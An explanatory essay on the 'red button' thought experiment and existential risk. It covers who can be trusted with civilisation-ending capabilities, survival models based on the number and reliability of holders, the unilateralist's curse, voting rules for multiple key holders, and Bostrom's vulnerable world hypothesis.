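# Can a civilisation stay safe as it grows more powerful? The red button and who should hold destructive power

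## The red button and the problem a lock does not solve

The red button is an imagined device that ends humanity when someone presses it. It stands for any capability of that scale, whether a nuclear arsenal, an engineered disease or something nobody has invented yet. Writers on catastrophe use it to ask whom a civilisation could trust with such a capability, and whether a civilisation can stay safe as it gains power. Both questions belong to the study of existential risk, the risk of events that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Unlike a real weapon, the button takes no money, skill or time to build and use, so the only things left to examine are the holder (any person, group or state able to use the capability) and the people who put the holder there.

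### Versions of the thought experiment

The thought experiment has no known single author. Several people seem to have come up with it independently, and their versions differ in the number of buttons and in what each writer wanted to find out.

In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) gave an early version of the red button, in which a single ruler has a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Smart was arguing against Karl Popper's proposal that ethics should aim at the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so a ruler who followed the proposal would have a duty to use the weapon. Smart thought this plainly wicked, and therefore a reason to reject the principle. Smart does not discuss who should hold the weapon, but the ruler is an awkward kind of holder, one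 who would use it out of conscience. Smart also saw that one familiar argument against tyranny fails in this case. The argument is that even a benevolent tyranny brings misery in the long run, but after the weapon was used, nobody would be left to suffer.

A second version gives the button to ordinary people. In *Is ever-more-powerful technology incompatible with civil freedom?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, Cervaise describes a passenger jet with a red button under a locked plastic cover in every armrest. A flight attendant explains that the cover will unlock once the plane is in the air, and that pressing the button will destroy the plane and kill everyone aboard. Cervaise assumes the passengers are average travellers, not terrorists, and asks how many flights would land before a curious passenger pressed the button, even with other planes already crashing. The larger worry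 in the thread is whether people will accept more and more government intrusion in exchange for feeling safe as ordinary people gain destructive power.

One poster called the analogy bad because most people have a knife within easy reach and do not stab themselves to see what it feels like. A three-year-old might, but almost everybody learns not to. This is fair to the typical passenger, but the flight is safe only if every passenger refrains, and the same poster conceded that technology might eventually let one disturbed person do damage from which others could not recover. Another poster pointed out that individuals have been gaining the means to kill for two centuries, yet most people are freer than their ancestors were. This is decent evidence that societies adapt, although all of those weapons left survivors who could adapt.

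In *A thought experiment on liberty and the survival of our species*, Maunder (2013) imagines that everyone on Earth has a button that destroys the planet, and assumes that a few thousand people would rush to press it. Maunder also assumes that knowledge of nature will keep growing and that people will share information ever more easily. From these premises, Maunder infers that someone will eventually learn how to build such a device, that the knowledge will spread, and that individuals will become able to act on it, so self-destruction looks inevitable.

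The figure of a few thousand is a guess, though a modest one (fewer than one person in a million). The argument is weaker where it moves from growing knowledge to a device that individuals can build, because the premises do not guarantee that a cheap one is physically possible. The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls such a thing a "recipe for ruin": a simple, inexpensive procedure that a small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects that people will find some if discovery continues under present institutions, and that artificial superintelligence would make this happen sooner, but he presents this as an opinion and does not argue it in detail. He also notes that whether a procedure counts as a recipe for ruin depends partly on circumstances. A pathogen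 that devastates one population may not harm another that is immune, and a missile is less dangerous if an effective shield came first. Maunder's premises therefore do not establish inevitability, but they do support the claim that if the device is possible and cheap, the good sense of nearly everybody will not be enough.

The cosmologist Martin Rees used nearly the same picture when introducing his book *Our Final Century?*. Rees wrote that if millions of people each had a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, one person's irrational act, or even error, could kill everyone. He doubted that a world would ever reach that point, and compared it to a house of cards too tall to build. He expected that long before technology put extinction within general reach, it would let millions of people cause disasters on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks, and that repeated shocks of that kind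 might make society corrode and regress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "easy nukes", a world where nuclear bombs are simple to make, is a similar scenario.

All of these versions vary the number of buttons or the number of people who can reach them. Torres (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that such counts leave out half of the problem. In Torres's example, World A has many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world, and virtually every citizen has access to them. World B has only one such weapon, and one-fourth of the population has access to it. Judged by the technology alone, B is clearly safer, but A is safer if peaceniks live in A and psychopaths live in B. The total danger depends on the pairing of agents with tools, so considering only the tools can lead us to rank two worlds in the wrong order.

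One-fourth of the present human population is about two billion people, so access in B is not tightly controlled. The example therefore does not tell us whether a world of peaceniks with open access would be safer than a world of psychopaths with one carefully watched holder. Nor does a gentle population make A safe. Torres (2016) separates terror (deliberate use) from error (accidental use) in *Agential Risks*, a longer treatment that also uses a button to identify who would press it on purpose. Torres suggests there that error may be the more likely end for a peaceful world full of deadly tools, and in the *Bulletin* article sees no apparent connection between moral character and avoiding mistakes.

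The red-or-blue-button poll that spread on social media in April 2026 is a different puzzle, about coordination. In the wording that Open Forum's *Them or us?* (2026) reproduces, everyone survives if more than half of the voters press blue. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive.

### From the button to the key holder

The natural response to a dangerous button is to lock it. A technical lock is a device or procedure, such as a code or a two-person rule, that prevents unauthorised use, and real nuclear weapons have them. This section traces, step by step, where the danger would go if engineers could make a perfect lock.

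If a red button that can end the world sits on a table in a public square, safety depends on everyone who walks by. Putting it under a steel cover that opens only with a code is an enormous improvement, because safety then depends only on whoever knows the code. But the cover can't protect against that person, since an angry, deluded or misinformed code holder can open it as easily as a wise one.

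Somebody has to appoint the key holder, and somebody has to choose a successor when the holder dies, retires or goes mad. An appointer who wanted the button pressed would only need to pick a holder willing to press it. The appointer's judgement therefore matters about as much as the holder's, and so does the judgement of anyone who can pressure or deceive the appointer.

Other people work on the lock or guard it. The engineer who installed it may have kept a copy of the code, and the guards spend their days closer to the button than any thief is likely to get. A legislature, a general staff, or whoever has just overthrown the government can change the rules for all of them. They can give the code to somebody else, require one signature instead of two, or have the cover removed because it slows things down in an emergency. Once the rules change, what used to be unauthorised use becomes authorised,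 and even a perfect lock will permit it.

Cervaise's airliner contains an example, although the thread does not discuss it. Every armrest cover has a working lock, and the danger begins when the crew follow the airline's procedure and release the locks. A better lock would not have saved the plane, though a different decision by the airline might have.

Requiring two officers to act together is safer than relying on one, because one officer's breakdown or accidental slip is no longer enough to set off the weapon. But in most organisations the same authority selects both officers, trains them and sends them their orders. If both believe the same false alarm, they will both turn their keys. An authority that can replace officers who refuse can also eventually find two who will obey.

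The chain of supervisors need not be endless, because supervision can loop back. A government may appoint the key holder and choose the judges, while courts can restrain that government and voters can remove it. Such arrangements sometimes work for a long time, so the regress does not show that safety is impossible. It supports the narrower claim that a lock can never be the last safeguard, because people must open it, maintain it and decide what counts as proper use. Safety therefore depends at some point on people who could misuse the capability but do not.

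Discussions of the button often confuse three questions. The first is whether anyone can stop unauthorised use, which is mostly a matter of engineering and policing. The second is who has the right to decide whether to use the capability, and who may appoint or remove that person, which is a matter of political legitimacy. The third is what the holders and the society around them must be like for the arrangement to stay safe. This concerns character, selection, institutions and habits, and it would remain a question even if everyone agreed on the answers to the other two. An arrangement can meet one of these requirements and fail another, since a usurper may have excellent locks, a lawfully elected holder may be paranoid, and a sane and lawful holder may have the code stolen.

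The answers Maunder collected from friends and acquaintances show how easily people switch between these questions. Some said secrets are necessary or a police state is inevitable, which are proposals about stopping unauthorised use. Another predicted that governments would exploit public fear of destruction to seize vast power, a worry about who gets to decide that a police state makes worse. Someone else thought individuals would notice that government protection was inadequate and police themselves, which is a guess about what society would be like.

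### Why not dismantle the button?

An obvious reply is that if nobody should ever press the button, nobody needs a key, and it is sensible to dismantle the button.

The reply is correct for a device whose only function is to end humanity, but real capabilities of this scale rarely come as separate devices with no other function. The classic statement of this difficulty is *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955), an essay published in *Fortune* magazine in June 1955. John von Neumann was a mathematician who co-founded game theory, contributed to the American hydrogen bomb and was serving on the US Atomic Energy Commission when the essay appeared. He argued that industrial societies since the eighteenth century had absorbed the tensions created by new technology by spreading over more territory and into larger political units. Now the effects of technology were reaching the scale of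 the globe, and there was no more room to spread into.

He then considered banning the most obnoxious technologies, but dismissed this as a "pseudosolution". He argued that technologies and their underlying sciences are so intertwined that, in the long run, a ban would work only if it ended all technological progress. Useful and harmful techniques also lie so close together that one can never "separate the lions from the lambs". As evidence, he cited military secrecy, where officials had worked hard to keep classified science separate from open science and had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. He gave climate control as a future example, because the knowledge needed to improve the weather would also serve for climatic warfare.

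The second reason concerns enforcement. Military secrecy may be worthwhile even if it gains only a few years' lead, but a ban on a civilisation-ending technology has to last. Because the harmful techniques have military uses and are closely related to profitable ones, every state has an incentive to cheat, so the ban must be worldwide. Von Neumann argued that an authority able to enforce it everywhere would need such scope and perfection that its existence would show the world had already solved its international problems, so it could not be the means of solving them. Enforcement also leads to the same regress as before, because whoever dismantles the button has to make sure that nobody rebuilds it, and inspectors with enough force behind them to do that hold a power that somebody must supervise.

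Von Neumann thought the third reason, a cultural one, was the most important. Prohibiting invention goes against the whole ethos of the industrial age, and he could imagine people accepting it only if the disasters they feared had already happened.

Some of the forecasts around von Neumann's argument have aged badly. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades, and that deliberate intervention in the climate would probably arrive in about the same time, on a scale hard to imagine. But the case against bans doesn't depend on those forecasts, only on the claim that dangerous and useful knowledge overlap heavily, which is hard to deny for nuclear physics and the biology of disease. The claim that the two can never be separated is much stronger, and a few years of leaky military secrecy are weak evidence for it. A ban that makes a weapon more expensive, or delays it by decades,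 may be worth having even if it can't last forever.

Nielsen quotes the essay at length and accepts most of it, but he finds a case that makes its argument very uncomfortable. Some recipes for ruin might be "dominant", meaning extremely hard to defend against no matter what other technologies exist. He gives the extreme example, which he considers implausible, of a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. The only protection would probably be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it. If von Neumann was right that nobody can suppress science selectively, a world with such a recipe within reach has no good options.

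Von Neumann offered no scheme in place of prohibition. He thought eliminating war would be much better, but revulsion at the First World War had failed to prevent another within twenty years, and he doubted that practical arguments alone would restrain people. That left a long sequence of small, correct decisions, for which he asked for patience, flexibility and intelligence. In effect, he had shifted his attention from the technology to the people in charge of it, but he said very little about how to find people with these qualities or keep them in office.

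### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

Staying safe requires making correct decisions over and over for a long time, and two terms help describe how demanding that is. The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year, if none has happened before. The cumulative risk is the chance that one happens at any time over a given period.

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1%, or one chance in a thousand each year, and never changes. The chance of getting through one year is 0.999. The chance of getting through two is 0.999 × 0.999, and so on, so the chance of surviving 1,000 years is

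0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

Civilisation has about a 37% chance of lasting the millennium. Almost nobody living under this arrangement would have reason to complain, because civilisation's chance of surviving is 99% over any ten years and 92% over an eighty-year life.

By the same arithmetic, how much a perfect lock helps depends on how much of the risk comes from unauthorised use. Suppose thieves, saboteurs and other unauthorised users account for nine-tenths of the 0.1% hazard rate, and authorised holders who press the button through malice, delusion or mistake account for the rest. A lock that stops all unauthorised use then cuts the rate to 0.01% and raises the chance of surviving 1,000 years from 37% to about 90%. If the proportions are reversed, the same lock cuts the rate only to 0.09%, and the chance of survival rises only to about 41%.

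## How survival depends on the number of holders and their reliability

The 0.1% hazard rate in those examples was an assumption. A more informative method is to calculate the rate from the number of people who could press the button and the chance that each of them does. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2019) does this with a two-parameter model.

### The two-parameter model

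Let E be the number of holders, and let P be the chance that any one of them presses the button in a given year. Assume that the holders act independently and that one press is enough. A single holder gets through the year without pressing with probability 1 − P. All E holders do so with probability (1 − P)^E, and they keep it up for y years with probability

S(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey).

The median survival time is the value of y at which this equals one half. When P is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − P is very close to −P, so

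median ≈ ln 2 / (EP) ≈ 0.7 / (EP).

The average survival time is a little longer than the median, but Sotos shows that it must be less than 1/(EP).

Only the product of E and P matters, so doubling the number of holders is as bad as making each of them twice as likely to press. With two holders, a median of 1,000 years requires P to be at most 0.00035, or about one chance in 2,900 each year. With a million holders and P at one in a billion, the median is only about 700 years, although people that reliable are hard to imagine. The formula gives the reliability that larger groups would need:

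| Number of holders | Highest yearly chance per holder for a median of 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 100 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 180,000 | 1 in 260 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 12 trillion |

Even these figures are lenient, because a median of 1,000 years means that civilisation has a 50% chance of ending sooner. For a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, P would have to be six to seven times smaller.

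The figure of 180,000 holders comes from Sotos's attempt to estimate E for biotechnology. In PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, he found about 180,000 authors with five or more papers on genetic techniques. If each had one chance in ten million of releasing a civilisation-ending pathogen in a given year, median survival would be about 39 years, rising to about 390 years at one chance in a hundred million. This fits Sotos's conclusion that median survival is decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about psychology and society.

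The PubMed count is decent evidence of how many people have relevant skills, but it is not a count of holders. Someone can write five papers on genetic techniques without being able to design, make and release a disease that kills everyone, and perhaps none of the 180,000 could. The count also misses people who have the skills but don't publish, such as technicians, company scientists and the staff of secret weapons programmes. It is most useful for estimating how many holders there would be if someone discovered and published a recipe for ruin that any experienced geneticist could follow. The number could then go from roughly zero to more than a hundred thousand very quickly.

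P is even harder to estimate, because the evidence has to come from surveys, experiments and the record of people who have attempted mass killing. A civilisation also can't learn P simply by waiting. If 180,000 holders went fifty years without a press, those nine million person-years would only rule out values of P above about one in three million, by the usual 95% standard. At that value the hazard rate is 6% a year and the median survival time is less than twelve years.

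### Changing the assumptions

The model leaves out defences. If vaccines, detectors and police stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, the effective P would be a hundred times smaller, and a median survival time of 39 years would become 3,900. This wouldn't require anyone's character to improve, but the defences would have to keep working, and an attacker who found a way around them might show others how.

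The model also holds E and P constant, which is probably too optimistic about E. Suppose there are 1,000 holders, each with a P of one in a million per year. If both numbers stay constant, the median survival time is about 690 years. If the number of holders doubles every ten years while P stays the same, the median falls to 56 years. To keep the hazard rate steady, P would have to halve every ten years.

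Holders may not act independently. A war or a shared ideology may lead them to press in the same years. For a given P, this lowers the yearly risk, because several presses in one year do no more harm than one, and more years pass with none. With 100 holders who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of pressing in a given year, the yearly risk is about 1% if they act independently, but only 0.01% if they all press in the same years. However, whatever makes holders act together may also raise P. One attack can inspire another, and a war gives many people a reason to press at once.

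Sotos claims that spreading P around its average always lowers survival. He is right about differences among holders. If two holders each have a 1% chance of pressing the button in a year, the probability that neither does is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. If one has a 2% chance and the other has none, it is 0.98. The average chance of pressing is the same in both cases, but the product is largest when the factors are equal.

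The loss in this example is tiny compared with how much one bad holder can raise the average risk. Suppose that 999 holders each have one chance in a million per year and the thousandth has one chance in a hundred. That person accounts for about nine-tenths of the danger. The median survival time is 63 years with this person in the group and about 690 years without, so removing that one holder does more good than making all the others ten times as reliable.

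Sotos's claim fails when the uncertainty is about a P that all the holders share. Suppose nobody knows whether human nature and institutions produce a hazard rate of 0.01% or 0.19%, and the two are equally likely. The average is again 0.1%, and a known rate of 0.1% gave a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years. But the chance is 90% at the low rate and 15% at the high one, which average about 53%. Uncertainty raises expected survival because the low rate increases the chance by more than the high rate reduces it. This doesn't make anyone safer, since a civilisation with the high rate still has only a 15% chance.

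The same point weakens Sotos's most ambitious suggestion, that this hazard could explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a universe that seems to have room for many. In his calculation, half of all civilisations survive one median lifetime, a quarter survive two, and only about one in 10^24 survives 80. He compares the hazard to the economist Robin Hanson's "Great Filter", which is whatever stops lifeless matter from eventually becoming a civilisation that spreads across space. But the calculation assumes that every civilisation faces the same median. If one in a million made the hazard negligible, about one in a million would survive, which is vastly more than one in 10^24.

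The silence of the sky may also need no explanation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that, once we treat the scientific uncertainties properly, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the Milky Way, or even in the observable universe. It adds that self-destruction would have to be extremely reliable to explain the silence, since destroying 99% of other civilisations would hardly help. If this is right, the silence is very weak evidence of how often holders press the button, and Sotos's estimate for humanity rests only on his values of E and P.

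### When one press does not kill everyone

Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, had already blamed biotechnology for the lack of any sign of other civilisations. Cooper argues that any community that reaches its space-faring age will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and will then destroy itself when some individual designs an "omnicidal pathogen". Cooper's model, as Sotos summarises it, assumes 10^10 people, each with a 10^−7 chance per year of launching an attack that kills half the population. Under these assumptions, civilisation lasts 8,000 years on average.

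If each of ten billion people had a one in ten million chance of launching an attack in a given year, there would be about 1,000 attacks a year. If a single attack ended civilisation, as in Sotos's model, the median survival time would be about six hours.

An attack that kills half the population also kills half of the potential attackers, so the average wait for the next attack doubles. If we ignore births, the average wait is about nine hours for the first attack and about eighteen for the second. Ten attacks take about a year and leave fewer than ten million people alive. Twenty-three take about 8,400 years and leave roughly 1,200.

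Births would halt the decline only once the population was small. If the population grows by 2% a year between attacks, growth and attacks balance at about 290,000 people. At 1%, they balance at about 140,000. This is a reconstruction from the summary figures, not Cooper's own derivation, but it suggests that only a small remnant would be alive for nearly all of the 8,000 years. The civilisation of ten billion would be gone within months. A remnant of a few thousand might lose the laboratories and skills needed to make pathogens. The attacks would then stop, but the remnant would no longer be a technical civilisation.

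An average lifetime can therefore mislead unless the population is also stated. Survival also depends heavily on whether a weapon kills everyone or only half. With identical holders, a civilisation lasts six hours in the first case and 8,000 years in the second, although few people would call the second outcome safe.

### Holders who mean well

P covers every reason for pressing, from malice to accident. Some holders would press because they believed it was right, as Smart's ruler would. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this danger grows with the number of holders, even if all of them are unbiased and care only about the common good.

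Suppose that several agents can each carry out some act alone. The act has a true value for the common good, which nobody knows. Each agent estimates this value with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), an agent acts mistakenly only when its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that all agents in a group of five refrain is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 58%. With four agents it is almost exactly half, and with twenty it is 97%.

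Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item's value most. The average estimate in a large group is usually close to the truth, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which gets further from the truth as the group grows. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet cheaply by spraying sulphates into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead.

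For a button whose only effect is to end humanity, the curse should be weak in a small group. If the true value is −5 on the same scale, each agent has only about three chances in ten million of mistaking it for positive, and five agents together have about one chance in 700,000. With a million agents, the chance that somebody acts is 25%. These figures also depend on the assumption that errors follow a normal distribution, in which extreme errors are very rare. Delusions and ideologies probably make them more common.

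The curse is more serious when an act has plausible benefits, as spreading a dangerous capability often does. In the late 1970s, according to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced it together and published it because they thought secrecy let a security elite control nuclear policy. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain a chain reaction and at first vowed to tell nobody, but after war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge either decision. In both cases, people acting on their own judgement spread knowledge that others had kept to themselves, so the curse can increase E as well as the chance that an existing holder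 acts.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They could share their information first, though this is awkward when the information is itself hazardous. They could require a higher estimate of an act's value before taking it. In one version of the model, where acts are as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. Or they could accept a decision procedure whether or not they agree with its result. In the five-agent example, even letting the tallest agent decide would cut the chance of a wrongful act from 58% to 16%, and a majority vote would cut it to about 3%.

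The curse depends on agents who act naively on their own impressions. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through what rational agents would do. An agent's choice makes a difference only if nobody else acts. If everyone simply followed their own impression, the fact that nobody else had acted would mean that everyone else thought the act was bad, so a rational agent should hesitate. But if everyone always held back, their inaction would no longer be evidence that the act was bad, and the agent might as well trust its own impression after all. The solution is to act only some of the time.

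In the post's example, fifteen agents have impressions that are right 75% of the time, and each acts on a favourable impression with a probability of about 15%. By the post's formula, if the act is harmful, the chance that someone commits it is about 43%, compared with almost 99% for naive agents. If the act is beneficial, there is an 18% chance that nobody carries it out. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time in either case, so communicating helps much more than acting rationally alone, though that also helps a good deal. Bostrom and colleagues had already recognised that rational agents could manage the curse, but they doubted that real people could do the calculation.

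Institutions can also protect against the unilateralist's curse without anyone knowing about it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that society often has protections already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later stages of testing exist to catch them. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where society has had no chance to learn from earlier mistakes. He gives the example of research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, because the researchers defended it with safety reviews designed for ordinary science. A civilisation-ending capability also fits his description, since society could not learn from having used it.

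Conformity has drawbacks too. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked, presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas also worried that the principle would help already powerful groups to coordinate. Society may be better off, for example, if the bosses of a criminal cartel find it hard to cooperate.

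Choosing who votes is particularly awkward for destructive weapons. A vote among holders leaves out people who lack the capability because they decided long ago that nobody should build it, so the voters are disproportionately people who thought it was worth having. Bostrom and colleagues discuss widening the vote to everyone the act would affect, but leave the matter open.

### Requiring several holders to agree

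A group can build a voting rule into the lock itself, as nuclear forces do when they require two people to act together. Suppose there are three holders. When nobody should use the capability, each has a 1% chance of wrongly assenting. When there is a legitimate order to use it, each has a 10% chance of failing to respond. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Wrongful use | Failure to act when ordered |
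|---|---|---|
| Any one holder can act | 2.97% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.0001% | 27.1% |

If any one holder can act, wrongful use happens unless all three refrain, so its probability is 1 − 0.99^3. Under the unanimous rule, all three must be mistaken at once, which has a probability of 0.01^3, or one in a million. Under the two-of-three rule, wrongful use happens if exactly two holders are mistaken, which can occur in three ways, or if all three are. The failure column uses the same calculation with 10% in place of 1%.

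A device that only ends humanity should never receive a legitimate order, so failing to act does no harm. Unanimity is clearly the best rule for it, and adding more holders who must all agree is better still. The choice is harder for a capability that someone may need to use, or that is meant to deter an enemy. A deterrent that fails 27% of the time may not deter, and its owners will be tempted to relax the unanimity rule. Bostrom and colleagues describe the same problem as the curse in reverse, because when everyone has to agree, the most pessimistic member decides, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. Requiring two of three holders to agree is a reasonable compromise here, since it cuts wrongful use a hundredfold compared with letting any one holder act, though it has a 2.8% failure rate.

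All of this assumes that the holders' errors are independent. Bostrom and colleagues say that a majority vote reduces shared bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent, and the biases of officers under one command often are not. Suppose that each holder wrongly assents 1% of the time, but that 0.1% of the time a convincing false alarm fools all three at once. A tenth of each holder's errors then have a common cause, and in the extreme case all of them could.

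| Rule | Wrongful use, independent errors | A tenth of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one holder can act | 2.97% | 2.78% | 1% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.12% | 1% |
| All three must agree | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 1% |

Correlation weakens the unanimous rule most, with even a small amount making wrongful use about a thousand times more likely. Adding holders beyond the third would not bring the probability below 0.1% per occasion, because the same false alarm would fool them too. With one occasion a year, the median survival time drops from about 690,000 years to about 690. Failures to respond can also have a common cause. If a communications breakdown prevents the order from reaching anyone on 1% of occasions, letting any one holder act no longer keeps the failure rate at 0.1%.

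A voting rule also covers only the group that adopts it. If ten states each have a button and a committee of three, E in Sotos's model is ten, and P is the chance that one committee goes wrong in a year. Suppose each committee uses the two-of-three rule and faces one dangerous occasion a year. If errors are independent, the median survival time is about 230 years. If a tenth of the errors within each committee are shared, it is 56 years. Switching every committee to unanimity would raise the median only to 69 years, whereas keeping the two-of-three rule and halving shared false alarms would raise it to 90.

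## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its critics

The committees in those calculations all worked for states, and the number of states with a button stayed at ten. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if an invention put the button within everybody's reach, or gave the states that hold it a good reason to press it. He argues that civilisation might then need far more policing and global governance than any society has had. His critics think a state with such powers could be the greater danger.

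### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. He adds that people can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

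Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb to show what a black ball might look like. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

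In this history Szilard can't keep the secret. His colleagues will keep publishing unless he explains the danger, and explaining it spreads the secret. If the American government closes every physics department, the dismissed physicists will wonder why, some will work it out, and scientists abroad will make the discovery independently. After a few cities are destroyed, governments might confiscate batteries and glass and shoot people for possessing them, but some people would have hidden a supply. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb, and the danger returns as soon as the survivors rebuild their industry.

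The story makes a good case that secrecy and confiscation would fail against an easy bomb, but it gives no evidence that the urn contains one. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a calculation that makes the idea less far-fetched. A one-kilotonne explosion releases about four trillion joules, which would cost roughly $50,000 as wholesale electricity. The American B83 warhead cost even less per kilotonne, about $8,000 in 2023 dollars. Energy is therefore not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. The main obstacle is obtaining the fissile material, and nobody could have known how hard that would be before studying nuclear physics.

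### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps developing, civilisation will at some point acquire capabilities that make its devastation "extremely likely", unless it has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
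- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's people or cuts global GDP by more than half for over a decade. Today, 15% would be about 1.2 billion deaths, which as a share of humanity is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. Almost seven billion people would still be alive, so a world can be vulnerable in this sense without containing a red button. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that concerns extinction and other permanent ruin, but he uses a lower threshold because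 he wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies.

The low bar makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, but it also weakens his argument. Humanity could probably recover from a disaster that killed 15% of people, but it might never recover from a drastic remedy that went wrong.

The hypothesis doesn't predict that civilisation is doomed, since the word "unless" leaves a way out. It also sets no time limit. Any hazard rate that stays above zero will eventually make a catastrophe nearly certain, so it matters a great deal in practice whether a black ball would devastate the world within five years or within fifty thousand. Some vulnerabilities would also be temporary. Once the easy bomb was invented, the world would be vulnerable until somebody invented an affordable defence, or permanently if no defence were possible.

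### Vulnerable or friendly?

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable, on present evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen calls the optimistic alternative the friendly world hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if they stay in the semi-anarchic condition. He implicitly believed this for most of his life, and thinks many people who work on technology treat it as obvious without arguing for it.

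Nielsen acknowledges that the friendly hypothesis is only a rough opposite of the vulnerable world hypothesis, and he sees a continuum of positions between them. Both could be true if a technology were almost certain to kill a fifth of humanity but very unlikely to end civilisation. The world would then be vulnerable by Bostrom's definition but still friendly by Nielsen's.

The best evidence for a friendly world is the long run of inventions that have not destroyed any civilisation, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose that people have made 500 million inventions without drawing a black ball. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record rules out only a risk greater than about one in 170 million per invention. If people now make ten million inventions a year, the record is still compatible with a yearly risk of about 6%. This calculation also assumes that new inventions are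 no more dangerous on average than old ones, which nuclear weapons and genetic engineering give us reason to doubt.

Another argument for optimism is that if a catastrophe were very easy to cause, one would already have happened by accident. Nielsen replies that accidents happen at random, and even simple matter can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of accidents would cover almost none of them, whereas someone who understands the science can search among the arrangements most likely to work.

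He illustrates this with an imaginary planet that has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and release more oxygen. An inhabitant who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. Only their ignorance of chemistry would protect the inhabitants from this recipe for ruin. Nielsen has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry. If it holds up, the example shows that a world can look safe to well-informed people and still be dangerous, though it doesn't make an equivalent danger on Earth any more likely.

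### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts black balls by how the damage comes about. In a Type-1 vulnerability, such as the easy bomb, destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can carry it out. The easier an attack is, the less damage each one has to do to devastate civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a disease that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

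A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors an incentive to cause destruction. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, missile submarines were very hard to find, so each superpower expected that the other could retaliate after any attack. If submarines had been easy to track, missile launches hard to detect, and nuclear weapons so fragile that one explosion destroyed others over a wide area, whichever side struck first might have escaped almost unharmed. Each side would then have had to worry that the other was about to strike.

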